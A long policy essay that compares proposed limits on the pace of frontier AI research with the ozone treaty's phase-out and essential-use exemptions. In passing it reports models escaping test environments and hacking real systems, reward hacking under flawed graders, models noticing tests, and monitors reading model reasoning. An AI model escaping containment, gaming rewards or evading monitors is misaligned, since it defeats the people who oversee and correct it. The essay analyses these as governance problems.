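3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

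The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signers left room for a law later, writing that it might eventually be sensible to make the steps legally binding.

The accord largely avoids the objections because it sets no limit on speed. It doesn't bind small companies, delay any cures or give China time to catch up, but a company could follow all four of its layers and still put each new model to work on its successor the same day. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. These had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

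Commentators disagree over enforcement of the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The signers also described it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

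Trump's position moved a little in November, but he did not endorse a binding limit. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary, like the accord.

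Congress may test that position in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

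## What a schedule for AI research could measure

A law that limited the speed of AI research would need a quantity to limit. The ozone negotiators counted weighted tonnes of chemicals, which suited a schedule of cuts for four reasons:

- Officials could count them from factory and customs records.
- The weights put every chemical and every country on one scale.
- A tonne of CFC-12 did as much damage in 1996 as in 1986.
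- A company could decide to make fewer tonnes next year, and the damage then fell.

The people who propose measures for AI have not used these four tests, but each of their candidates passes some and fails others.

### Days of waiting

A schedule could set how many days a company must wait before using a new model to help build the next one. A day is the same length at every company, an auditor can count days, and a regulator can add more of them. With a 60-day wait, a chain of models that each help build the next could grow by at most six models a year, however fast research becomes. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26.

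Better algorithms erode a required wait less than one might expect, because if they shorten the release cycle, the wait takes up more of it. A 60-day wait is a third of a six-month cycle and all of a two-month one. But the rule doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, and better algorithms could make those improvements larger.

Developers could most easily game a waiting period by arguing about when it starts or whether it applies. Wang proposes that the developer file each model with an auditor, which would settle when the wait starts. But Wang and Amodei would both cover only models much more capable than earlier ones, so a limit in days still needs some measure of capability to decide which models have to wait.

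### Compute, and how better methods erode a cap

Compute seems the closest equivalent to the tonnes used in the ozone treaty. It comes from expensive chips in large data centres, and lawmakers already use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's training data. A cap on the compute used in a single training run would restrict a model's size and how long a company could train it. A company could partly avoid the cap by training several specialised models instead of one general one, or by training a small model on a large existing model's answers.

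Better algorithms are a bigger problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold improvement each year. Progress may have sped up since. Cotra estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was finding better methods two to three times as fast as before. If the earlier rate was threefold a year, doubling the pace would mean a ninefold improvement each year (3²), and tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement (3³).

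Suppose a law caps every training run at 10²⁶ FLOPs and never changes the number. The table shows how much compute a company would need with today's methods to match a run at the cap:

| Time since the cap began | Methods improve 3 times a year | 9 times a year | 27 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

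The legislature would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year in the slowest case, and by 96% in the fastest, to keep capability constant. The last column is probably too high, because it applies one company's recent burst to an older estimate for the whole field, and because some improvements only help in runs larger than the cap would allow. But even the first column shows a 27-fold increase in three years under a fixed cap.

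Something like this has already happened to the thresholds in state law. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, many of them far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. EconoTimes' figure of 10²⁷ for leading models evidently does not hold for Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever training a model above 10²⁶. A cap at that level might therefore not restrict one of the leading companies at all. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the threshold that defines a large developer to be lowered to 10²⁵.

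A regulator could weight compute as the ozone treaty weights chemicals, with weights that can be revised by adjustment, and count each FLOP more heavily every year as methods improve. To set the weight, it would need to know how fast methods were improving, but companies keep their best methods secret.

The alternative is to cap all the compute that a company spends on making models more capable, including experiments. This would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. It also requires a definition of "capabilities activities", which Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to supply. They ask that a definition meet three conditions:

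1. Cutting the compute it covers substantially slows AI progress.
2. This remains true when companies rearrange or rename their work to escape it.
3. Reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want to count less, so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety research and on giving outsiders access to their models. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through, and they ignore activities that use little compute. Westover and Sheffield would also count narrow safety work or product development if experts found the boundary too hard to apply.

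The form of the cap matters as much as the definition. Larsen and Dean propose capping research at 15% of a company's compute, but a company that doubles its chips can do twice as much research under that cap. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by setting its limits as percentages of the level in a fixed past year.

### Scores on capability tests

A limit on test scores would apply to what a model can do, however it was built, so more efficient training would not loosen it. The disadvantage is that nobody knows the score until the model exists, so the limit could stop a company from using a model but couldn't easily stop it from making one.

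Individual tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, dates from 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting the results. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Harder tests are expensive to make. Anthropic says the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could already work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. At that rate, 16 hours would become 128 in a year. Testing such a model would require paying skilled people to spend more than three working weeks on each task.

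An index can stay in use after the tests in it are replaced. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests using item response theory, a method examiners use when pupils sit different papers. In the theory's usual form, a model's expected score on a test is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because no model has to take every test, the index can replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one and keep the same scale.

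Two versions of the index may still give different scores. Anthropic's AECI uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI* explains that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A company could also submit a weakened version of a model, or submit its public model while using a stronger one internally, so a law would have to require testing the internal model.

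### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity can be measured before a model has finished training.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. To calculate the loss, the tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that actually came next, then reverses the sign. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss for GPT-3.5 was about 0.99. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the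 probability is about 47%.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has privately tracked the measure since at least 2019, testing its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. By November, an unreleased model had reached 0.732, so models may soon reach the range that OpenAI considers transformative.

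Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Pachocki prefers loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as tests do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

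On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would evolve, and companies would pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Yet in a September essay, "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to The Rundown AI.

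These limits would move in the opposite direction from the ozone schedule. CFC allowances shrank on fixed dates until they reached zero, while OpenAI's limits would let AI become more capable each time safety research reached a milestone. But companies that kept to the rule would have to stop at each limit unless they met the milestone for passing it.

The proposal got a friendly reception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Cotra calling perplexity "a natural metric to track" and urges Anthropic to publish its own numbers or explain what is wrong with the measure. Anthropic did both four days later.

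### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses from 2023 onwards, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These losses can't be ranked against OpenAI's 0.732. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures its loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

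Kaplan has three objections to loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show this when their losses are set beside their AECI scores, as reported by 机器之心:

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

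In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch's index to their perplexity and release date. Among models of equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, with a range from about a third to three-quarters of the current speed. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into the later stages of training, which might then improve faster than they do now.

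The second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so nothing would discourage this. Ivanov's extreme case is a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could have any level of capability. Kaplan argues that a company that wanted a low AECI score would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and that auditors could more easily catch the lie.

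Kaplan's third objection is that capping the first stage of training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a flaw in how a task awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. To support the objection, Kaplan published scores for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test. The comparison supports the claim that larger models respond better to alignment training, but it doesn't show what happens when a company gives a small model much more reinforcement learning.

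OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the people and programs that read that reasoning can catch less. Kaplan agrees that this happens but expects the monitoring programs to improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

The first two objections are enough to rule out a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add an index such as ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. So the two companies agree more on what to track than on which measurement to limit. A common AECI limit would currently restrict Anthropic first, since its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. That makes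 it harder to dismiss Kaplan's preference as self-interest, although some of the gap may arise because Anthropic tests its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

### The share of research done by AI, and the speed-up

The worry about recursive self-improvement is about the research itself, which tests and perplexity don't measure because they describe models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute.

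A limit on AI's share of research work would directly target the loop in which models build models. But the share is hard to define when people and models work on the same piece of code, and a company could lower the reported figure by having staff approve every step without reading much. The share also becomes less informative as it rises. If AI's share of the code goes from 80% to 90%, it has risen by only an eighth, while the human work per line has halved. The limit would also weaken as models improve, since a strong model doing half the research may achieve more than a weak one doing 80%.

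The speed-up of research is the measure closest to what people fear, and Anthropic's safety policy already uses it as a threshold. It works less well as a limit, because a company can decide to use 20% less compute next year but can't decide to have 20% fewer useful ideas. It also requires comparing the actual pace with one that nobody observed. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A company that wanted a low result could redact evidence, reorganise its projects or choose an earlier period that was already fast as the baseline.

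The parties to the ozone treaty limited tonnes of chemicals and used measurements of the atmosphere to help decide when those limits were too weak. A schedule for AI could limit days or research compute, which companies control, and use test scores, loss and the measured speed-up to decide when to tighten those limits.

### How fast a schedule could be revised

The ozone panels report at least every four years. Anthropic released five of its strongest models between April and November 2026, or about one every eight weeks. At that pace, it would release more than 25 between assessments four years apart.

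Even the treaty's adjustments would be slow compared with AI progress. Between June and November 2026, the AECI score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 169.9 to 179.4, or about 1.9 points a month. The first ozone adjustments took 14 months. At that pace, the score would rise about 27 points in the same time, which is the gap between o3 (April 2025) and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026).

An agency could act faster than a treaty body, but it would still have to wait for evidence. If each revision needed a study as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the agency could revise the schedule about once every three months at most, and one or two new models would appear during each study. Each revision would therefore have to set limits for models that nobody had yet tested. The ozone panels also had to make predictions, but theirs were about how soon factories could replace a known chemical.

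### Who could supply the evidence

Several bodies already do part of the work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that at a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about testing, and 16 companies made safety commitments. The foundation argued in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that such commitments give them. Government institutes have technical staff and can test models before release, but mostly depend on companies to give them access.

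The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, most closely resembles the ozone treaty's science panel. About a hundred experts summarise published research each year, with shorter updates in between, and they make no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts who also report yearly and may not prescribe policy. Both groups could give governments a shared account of the risks, but they work largely from published evidence, and the most important evidence about automated AI development is inside the companies.

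METR has seen some of that evidence, but it has no legal power to demand access or to publish what a company redacts. Kaplan's reply relies on embedded evaluators to test unreleased models, which would help if companies let the evaluators publish their findings.

None of these bodies does the job of the ozone treaty's technology panel, which told governments how fast the industry could make cuts. An AI counterpart would need engineers who know how much research a company could do on, say, half its current compute. AI companies employ almost all of these engineers and would probably not lend them to a panel until a first limit with scheduled cuts was in force.

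### Limits that tighten automatically

A law could rely less on revisions by including a formula. It might, for example, cut the compute cap by two-thirds every year to offset a threefold annual improvement in methods. If methods improved ninefold instead, the effective limit would still triple every year. If they improved less than threefold, the rule would become stricter than intended, and companies would have good grounds to ask for relief. This second error is easier to correct, because the companies it hurts have the data to prove it.

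The other option is a trigger, such as a rule that raises the waiting period from 60 to 90 days as soon as AI research at a company runs at twice its earlier speed. On METR's figures for Anthropic, the wait would stay at 60 days if the law used the central estimate of 1.9 and rise to 90 if it used the upper end of the interval, 2.8. Using the upper end would give companies a reason to disclose more, since better evidence would narrow the interval, while using the lower end would reward them for redacting evidence.

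## Which uses could be exempted, and what exemptions did in the ozone treaty

A limit on the use of new AI models would restrict some work that its supporters want to continue, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour. The ozone negotiators had the same problem with medicine. When industrialised countries ended most CFC production in January 1996, millions of people with asthma still used CFC inhalers, and drug companies had barely begun to sell replacements.

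The parties to the ozone treaty let some production continue under demanding requirements for each applicant, and production of CFCs for inhalers eventually fell to zero. A looser exemption for the pesticide methyl bromide led to years of argument.

### The test for an essential use

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed on four conditions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets out:

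- The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- No technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is acceptable for the environment and health.
- The country has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and the emissions from it.
- Existing stocks, banked or recycled, cannot supply enough of the chemical at the quality required.

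A use counts as essential if it is necessary and has no alternative. Even then, a country may make or import more of the chemical only if it has also cut waste and existing stocks are not enough. Several governments asked for new halon for fire protection in 1994, but the parties authorised none because enough could be recycled from existing equipment and storage tanks.

An American inhaler company's request went through these steps:

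1. The company applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).
2. The American government nominated the use to the Ozone Secretariat at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on it.
3. TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, and its medical committee checked the quantity, looked for stocks and ways to cut emissions, and proposed steps to bring in substitutes sooner. Their report was due at least three months before the meeting.
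4. A working group of the parties discussed the report and made a recommendation.
5. The parties authorised a number of tonnes for a particular year.
6. The EPA divided the tonnes among companies, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had judged how much patients needed.

In its later reports, TEAP also had to consider which uses should no longer qualify. A company that wanted CFCs for another year had to make its case again.

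### How the inhaler exemption ended

This kind of inhaler is a small pressurised can whose propellant drives a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Drug companies settled on HFCs as the new propellant fairly early. But HFCs did not work with the old valves and ingredients, so the companies had to redesign each product and put it through clinical trials.

In 1996, the FDA approved the first American CFC-free inhaler for albuterol, the most common drug for asthma attacks. The agency kept the exemption for CFC inhalers at first because patients would otherwise have depended on a single product. Under a rule it adopted in 2002, a drug sold by several companies would lose its exemption only when at least two CFC-free versions were on the market, their makers could supply enough, patients had used them for at least a year, and they served the people who needed them. In 2005, the FDA found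 that albuterol met these conditions and banned sales of the old inhalers after 2008.

Companies moved well before that date. The EPA's allocation of CFCs for inhalers fell 91%, from 1,820.48 tonnes in 2005 to 167 tonnes in 2007. The parties had added pressure in 2003 by deciding to refuse further exemptions to any industrialised country without a plan for ending CFC albuterol inhalers.

Some drug companies also stood to gain, because the old inhalers were cheap generics while the new ones were protected by patents. Patients paid part of the higher price. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average amount privately insured Americans with asthma paid per albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 in 2008, while their use of the drug fell only slightly.

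Other countries took longer. For 2014, the parties authorised 235.05 tonnes of CFCs for China and 212 tonnes for Russia, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2*. They were concerned that Russia was late converting its factories, but welcomed its intention to make no more requests. They encouraged both countries to look for CFCs in existing stockpiles first. They also asked all parties to speed up the registration of CFC-free inhalers and to consider banning new CFC inhalers, even those already approved by regulators. China received the last inhaler exemption, about 183 tonnes for 2015, nearly twenty years after the phase-out in industrialised countries.

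Some uses outside medicine lasted almost as long. The Ozone Secretariat's *Essential uses*, an index of the parties' decisions, lists seven decisions on CFC-113 for the Russian aerospace industry, which used it as a cleaning solvent. The allowance fell from 150 tonnes in 2007 to 75 in 2015. Both cases suggest that an exemption can last for decades after a ban takes effect and still shrink, provided someone has to request it again.

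### The fight over methyl bromide

Farmers kill worms, fungi and weeds by pumping methyl bromide gas into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Industrialised countries had to phase out the gas by 2005, except for critical uses. In Decision IX/6 (1997), the parties defined a use as critical if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no feasible alternative suited to the crop and the circumstances.

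Both parts of this test were easier to meet than the test for CFCs. A use could qualify because it was valuable to a market, even if it didn't protect anyone's health. The parties didn't define "significant", and they let the nominating country decide whether its own use met the test. Alternatives also counted only if they suited local conditions. California, for example, limited how much of one substitute, 1,3-dichloropropene, farmers could apply in each township, so a grower might have no alternative because the neighbours had used up the limit.

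The United States asked for an exemption of almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, or about 39% of its 1991 baseline. The treaty had limited its consumption to 30% of that baseline in 2003 and 2004, so critics could fairly object that the exemption would allow more consumption after the phase-out than the treaty had allowed just before it. The parties could not agree in Nairobi in November 2003, and held the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history in Montreal the following March.

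The compromise gave eleven countries about 13,400 tonnes for 2005, of which 8,942 went to the United States. That was 35% of the American baseline, but new production and imports could supply only 30% of the baseline. The rest had to come from stocks.

The condition on stocks depended on each government's willingness to apply it. American companies held about 13,000 tonnes in stock at the start of 2005, more than the country's allowance for the year, but the EPA still permitted new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and lost in 2006, when a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions as law.

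American authorisations then fell steadily, to about 3,200 tonnes for 2010 and 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year the country had one. Growers had switched to other fumigants and to plastic films that keep more of the gas in the soil.

Exporters and port officials use methyl bromide to kill pests in logs, wooden pallets and fruit that cross borders. The treaty leaves this quarantine use out of its controls altogether, with no nomination required and no limit on tonnage. Quarantine treatment has used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for decades, and by the mid-2010s it far exceeded all the critical uses combined.

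At the parties' 2013 meeting, all 183 parties that had reported data were in full compliance, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the treaty's executive secretary listed critical uses and quarantine among the remaining challenges. Exempted use is legal, so it doesn't count as a breach however large it grows.

### Why one exemption shrank quietly

| | CFCs for inhalers | Methyl bromide, critical uses | Methyl bromide, quarantine |
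|---|---|---|---|
| What an applicant had to show | A need for health or safety, with no alternative | Significant market disruption, with no alternative | Nothing |
| Amount | Set for particular years | Set for particular years | No limit |
| Outcome | US allocation fell 91% from 2005 to 2007; last exemption covered 2015 | US authorisations fell 97% from 2005 to 2016 | Roughly steady |

The FDA could apply the inhaler test by counting the approved products and checking how much their makers could supply. For methyl bromide, somebody had to judge how much lost income counted as a disruption for thousands of growers with different soils, pests and local rules. Companies that had developed new inhalers also wanted the old ones off the market, while strawberry growers gained nothing from the end of methyl bromide.

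Still, both exemptions that the parties renewed in fixed amounts shrank by more than 90%. The wording of the exemption test seems to have affected how much the parties fought and how long the reductions took, while the recurring limit on tonnage kept bringing the total down.

### The exceptions in the AI proposals

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Amodei's proposed law would have much the same effect. The clause Lifland quotes bars using a new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", so work with any other purpose needs no exemption.

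This exemption has the same structure as the one for quarantine use, though nobody in the AI debate seems to make the comparison. Whether the limit applies depends on the purpose of the work. There is no cap on the amount, the permission never comes up for renewal, and the company makes the first judgement about whether its work qualifies. An auditor who disagrees would have to show that the work was capabilities research, whereas an inhaler company had to show that it needed the CFCs.

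Wang's exception is narrower because it covers only safety testing. For example, staff could test whether the model lies, but could not have it write a program to monitor other models.

Wang adds an emergency exception that lets an auditor release one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. In Wang's example, a model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. A standards body or legislature must then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed number of days, which Wang does not specify.

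The ozone treaty has had a similar rule since 1997. A country in an emergency can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide simply by notifying the Secretariat, and the parties review the case at their next meeting. The 20-tonne limit keeps a false alarm from doing much harm. Wang's rule specifies the model and the incident but not how many copies of the model may run or for how long. A limit is more important there than in the ozone rule, because revoking the permission later would not undo any research the copies had already done.

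### Three requests under the ozone test

None of the AI proposals contains a version of the essential-use test, but its four conditions can be adapted. Emissions would correspond to any improvements the exempted work made to later models, and existing stocks to the older models that have already completed their wait.

Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 under a 60-day wait and asks to use it for three purposes before April 30:

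| Condition | Running alignment tests on the model | Repairing a security flaw | Making training cheaper, so that safety tests cost less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for safety | Yes | Yes, if the flaw is serious | Only indirectly |
| No feasible alternative | Yes, because the tests must run on this model | Sometimes | No, the company can spend more on tests |
| Little benefit to later models | Yes, if the results stay out of training | Usually | No |
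| Older models can't do the job | They can't be the test subject, but can run many of the tests | The company has to show this | They can do part of it |
| Decision | Allow for every new model | Allow for a named flaw and a limited time | Refuse |

**Alignment tests** have to be run on the new model, because it is the thing being tested. An older model can do much of the test design, grading and write-up, and would have less reason than the new model to go easy on the new model's copies. Anthropic has separated testing from general use at least once. In Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei describes holding back the full internal deployment of a frontier model while staff continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

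The ozone treaty's approach to laboratory work would suit this case. The parties gave it a general exemption, with no separate nomination for each use, on condition that suppliers sold the chemicals at high purity and in small containers. Containers such as ten-millilitre glass ampoules were impractical for industrial uses like filling a factory's cooling system. A comparable barrier for AI would be to run the tests on separate machines with no access to the company's training code, and to forbid training on the transcripts. Anthropic already has restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh.

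Testing is itself risky, however. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems. An exemption for testing would therefore also need to require containment.

Exempting security repairs makes sense in principle. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A thief who copied a new model's weights during the waiting period could use the model immediately, and the rule would then restrict only the company that obeyed it.

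Approving each repair separately would be difficult because there are so many. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed during its pretraining delay. If each issue needed a request and an auditor spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. The company would reasonably ask for a general permission instead, which would again leave "security work" without a limit.

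The condition on stocks offers a solution. The company would first try its older models on every item on the list and request the new one only for those where they failed. That should leave a much shorter list, with evidence that each request was necessary. For a flaw that attackers were already using, Wang's emergency permission would be quicker, but it would have to cover more than damage by AI models.

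There is a safety argument for exempting work on cheaper training. Researchers test methods for catching deceptive models by deliberately training models with a hidden flaw and checking whether the methods find it. If training cost half as much, they could run twice as many of these experiments on the same budget.

The company's other training would also need half as much compute. Suppose it uses 90 units of compute to make models more capable and 10 for safety experiments. If each unit now does twice as much, the company gains the equivalent of 90 units of capabilities work and 10 units of safety work. Nine-tenths of the gain is therefore capabilities work, which the waiting period is supposed to delay. The company could get the same extra safety work without an exemption by moving 10 units from capabilities to safety.

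### Work that is both safety and capabilities research

Even a narrower request, such as making only the tests cheaper, would be hard to limit to testing. To run a test, the company has the model attempt a task and then scores the result. The reinforcement learning stage of training repeats the same two steps an enormous number of times, so code that makes testing cheaper may make that stage cheaper too.

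The best-known example of the overlap is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work because they wanted models to follow people's intentions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A regulator would have been right to classify this work as safety research, but it also gave companies a much better product.

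Claude's research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one has the same double use. People need such methods to oversee AI more capable than they are, but a company could also use them to train models on tasks no human can grade. When researchers repair a grading program that rewards a model for cheating, the model becomes both more honest and better at the task.

Monitoring comes closer to pure safety work, since a program that watches a model and blocks dangerous actions doesn't make the model smarter. But a company with a reliable monitor can let more agents run unattended, which may speed up its research.

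The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. It thinks regulators would find the two very hard to tell apart, both for this reason and because the company doing the research knows much more about it than they do.

In the group's main scenario, the overlap between safety and capabilities research would in effect double the capabilities compute that the rule was meant to allow. A company must use 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. If the company could use 50% of its compute for capabilities, the same extra 5% would add only a tenth. A loose exemption is therefore worth more to companies under a stricter limit, and they would have more reason to stretch it.

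### Amounts, expiry dates, publication and outside review

By default, the group would allow exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Dropping them all would be a serious loss, because a waiting period during which nobody may test the model only postpones the danger. It would be better to look for restrictions that make an exception hard to abuse.

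A limit on quantity works even when nobody can classify the research. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% of compute, low enough to be acceptable "even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities", and raise it towards 25% if the results were good. Under a waiting period, the equivalent would be to give the new model a fixed amount of compute for safety and security work. A limit of this kind is probably the most useful thing to copy from the ozone exemptions, and Amodei's outline doesn't include one. But like any fixed cap on compute, it would allow more work each year unless somebody lowered it.

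Expiry dates would be more useful for exempted categories than for single models, whose exemptions expire anyway when the wait ends. If the exemption for "security work" lapsed every year unless the regulator renewed it, companies would have to show that they still needed new models. Older models would have become more capable by then, so some requests approved one year should be refused the next. Albuterol inhalers containing CFCs lost their exemption in this way once enough CFC-free versions were on sale. Companies might still argue every year, perhaps correctly, that attackers had improved too.

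**Publication.** The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results of all work done with the compute set aside for safety, along with most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly check that the work was public, which is much easier than deciding its purpose. To stop companies from passing off other work as safety research, the regulator could ban safety research on the rest of their compute.

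The group worries that if everything is public, a company may not want to use its best code in safety experiments, and the results will then be less informative about its real models. The group would therefore allow some exceptions agreed beforehand, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask an auditor for others. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress was made public.

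Publication would suit alignment research better than security work. A company can't publish a flaw before repairing it, and even then attackers can use the details for as long as other people run the old software. Publication reduces the incentive to cheat, but it makes mistakes more harmful. If safety research happens to produce a much cheaper way to train, publishing it speeds up every company in the industry, which a secret leak would not do.

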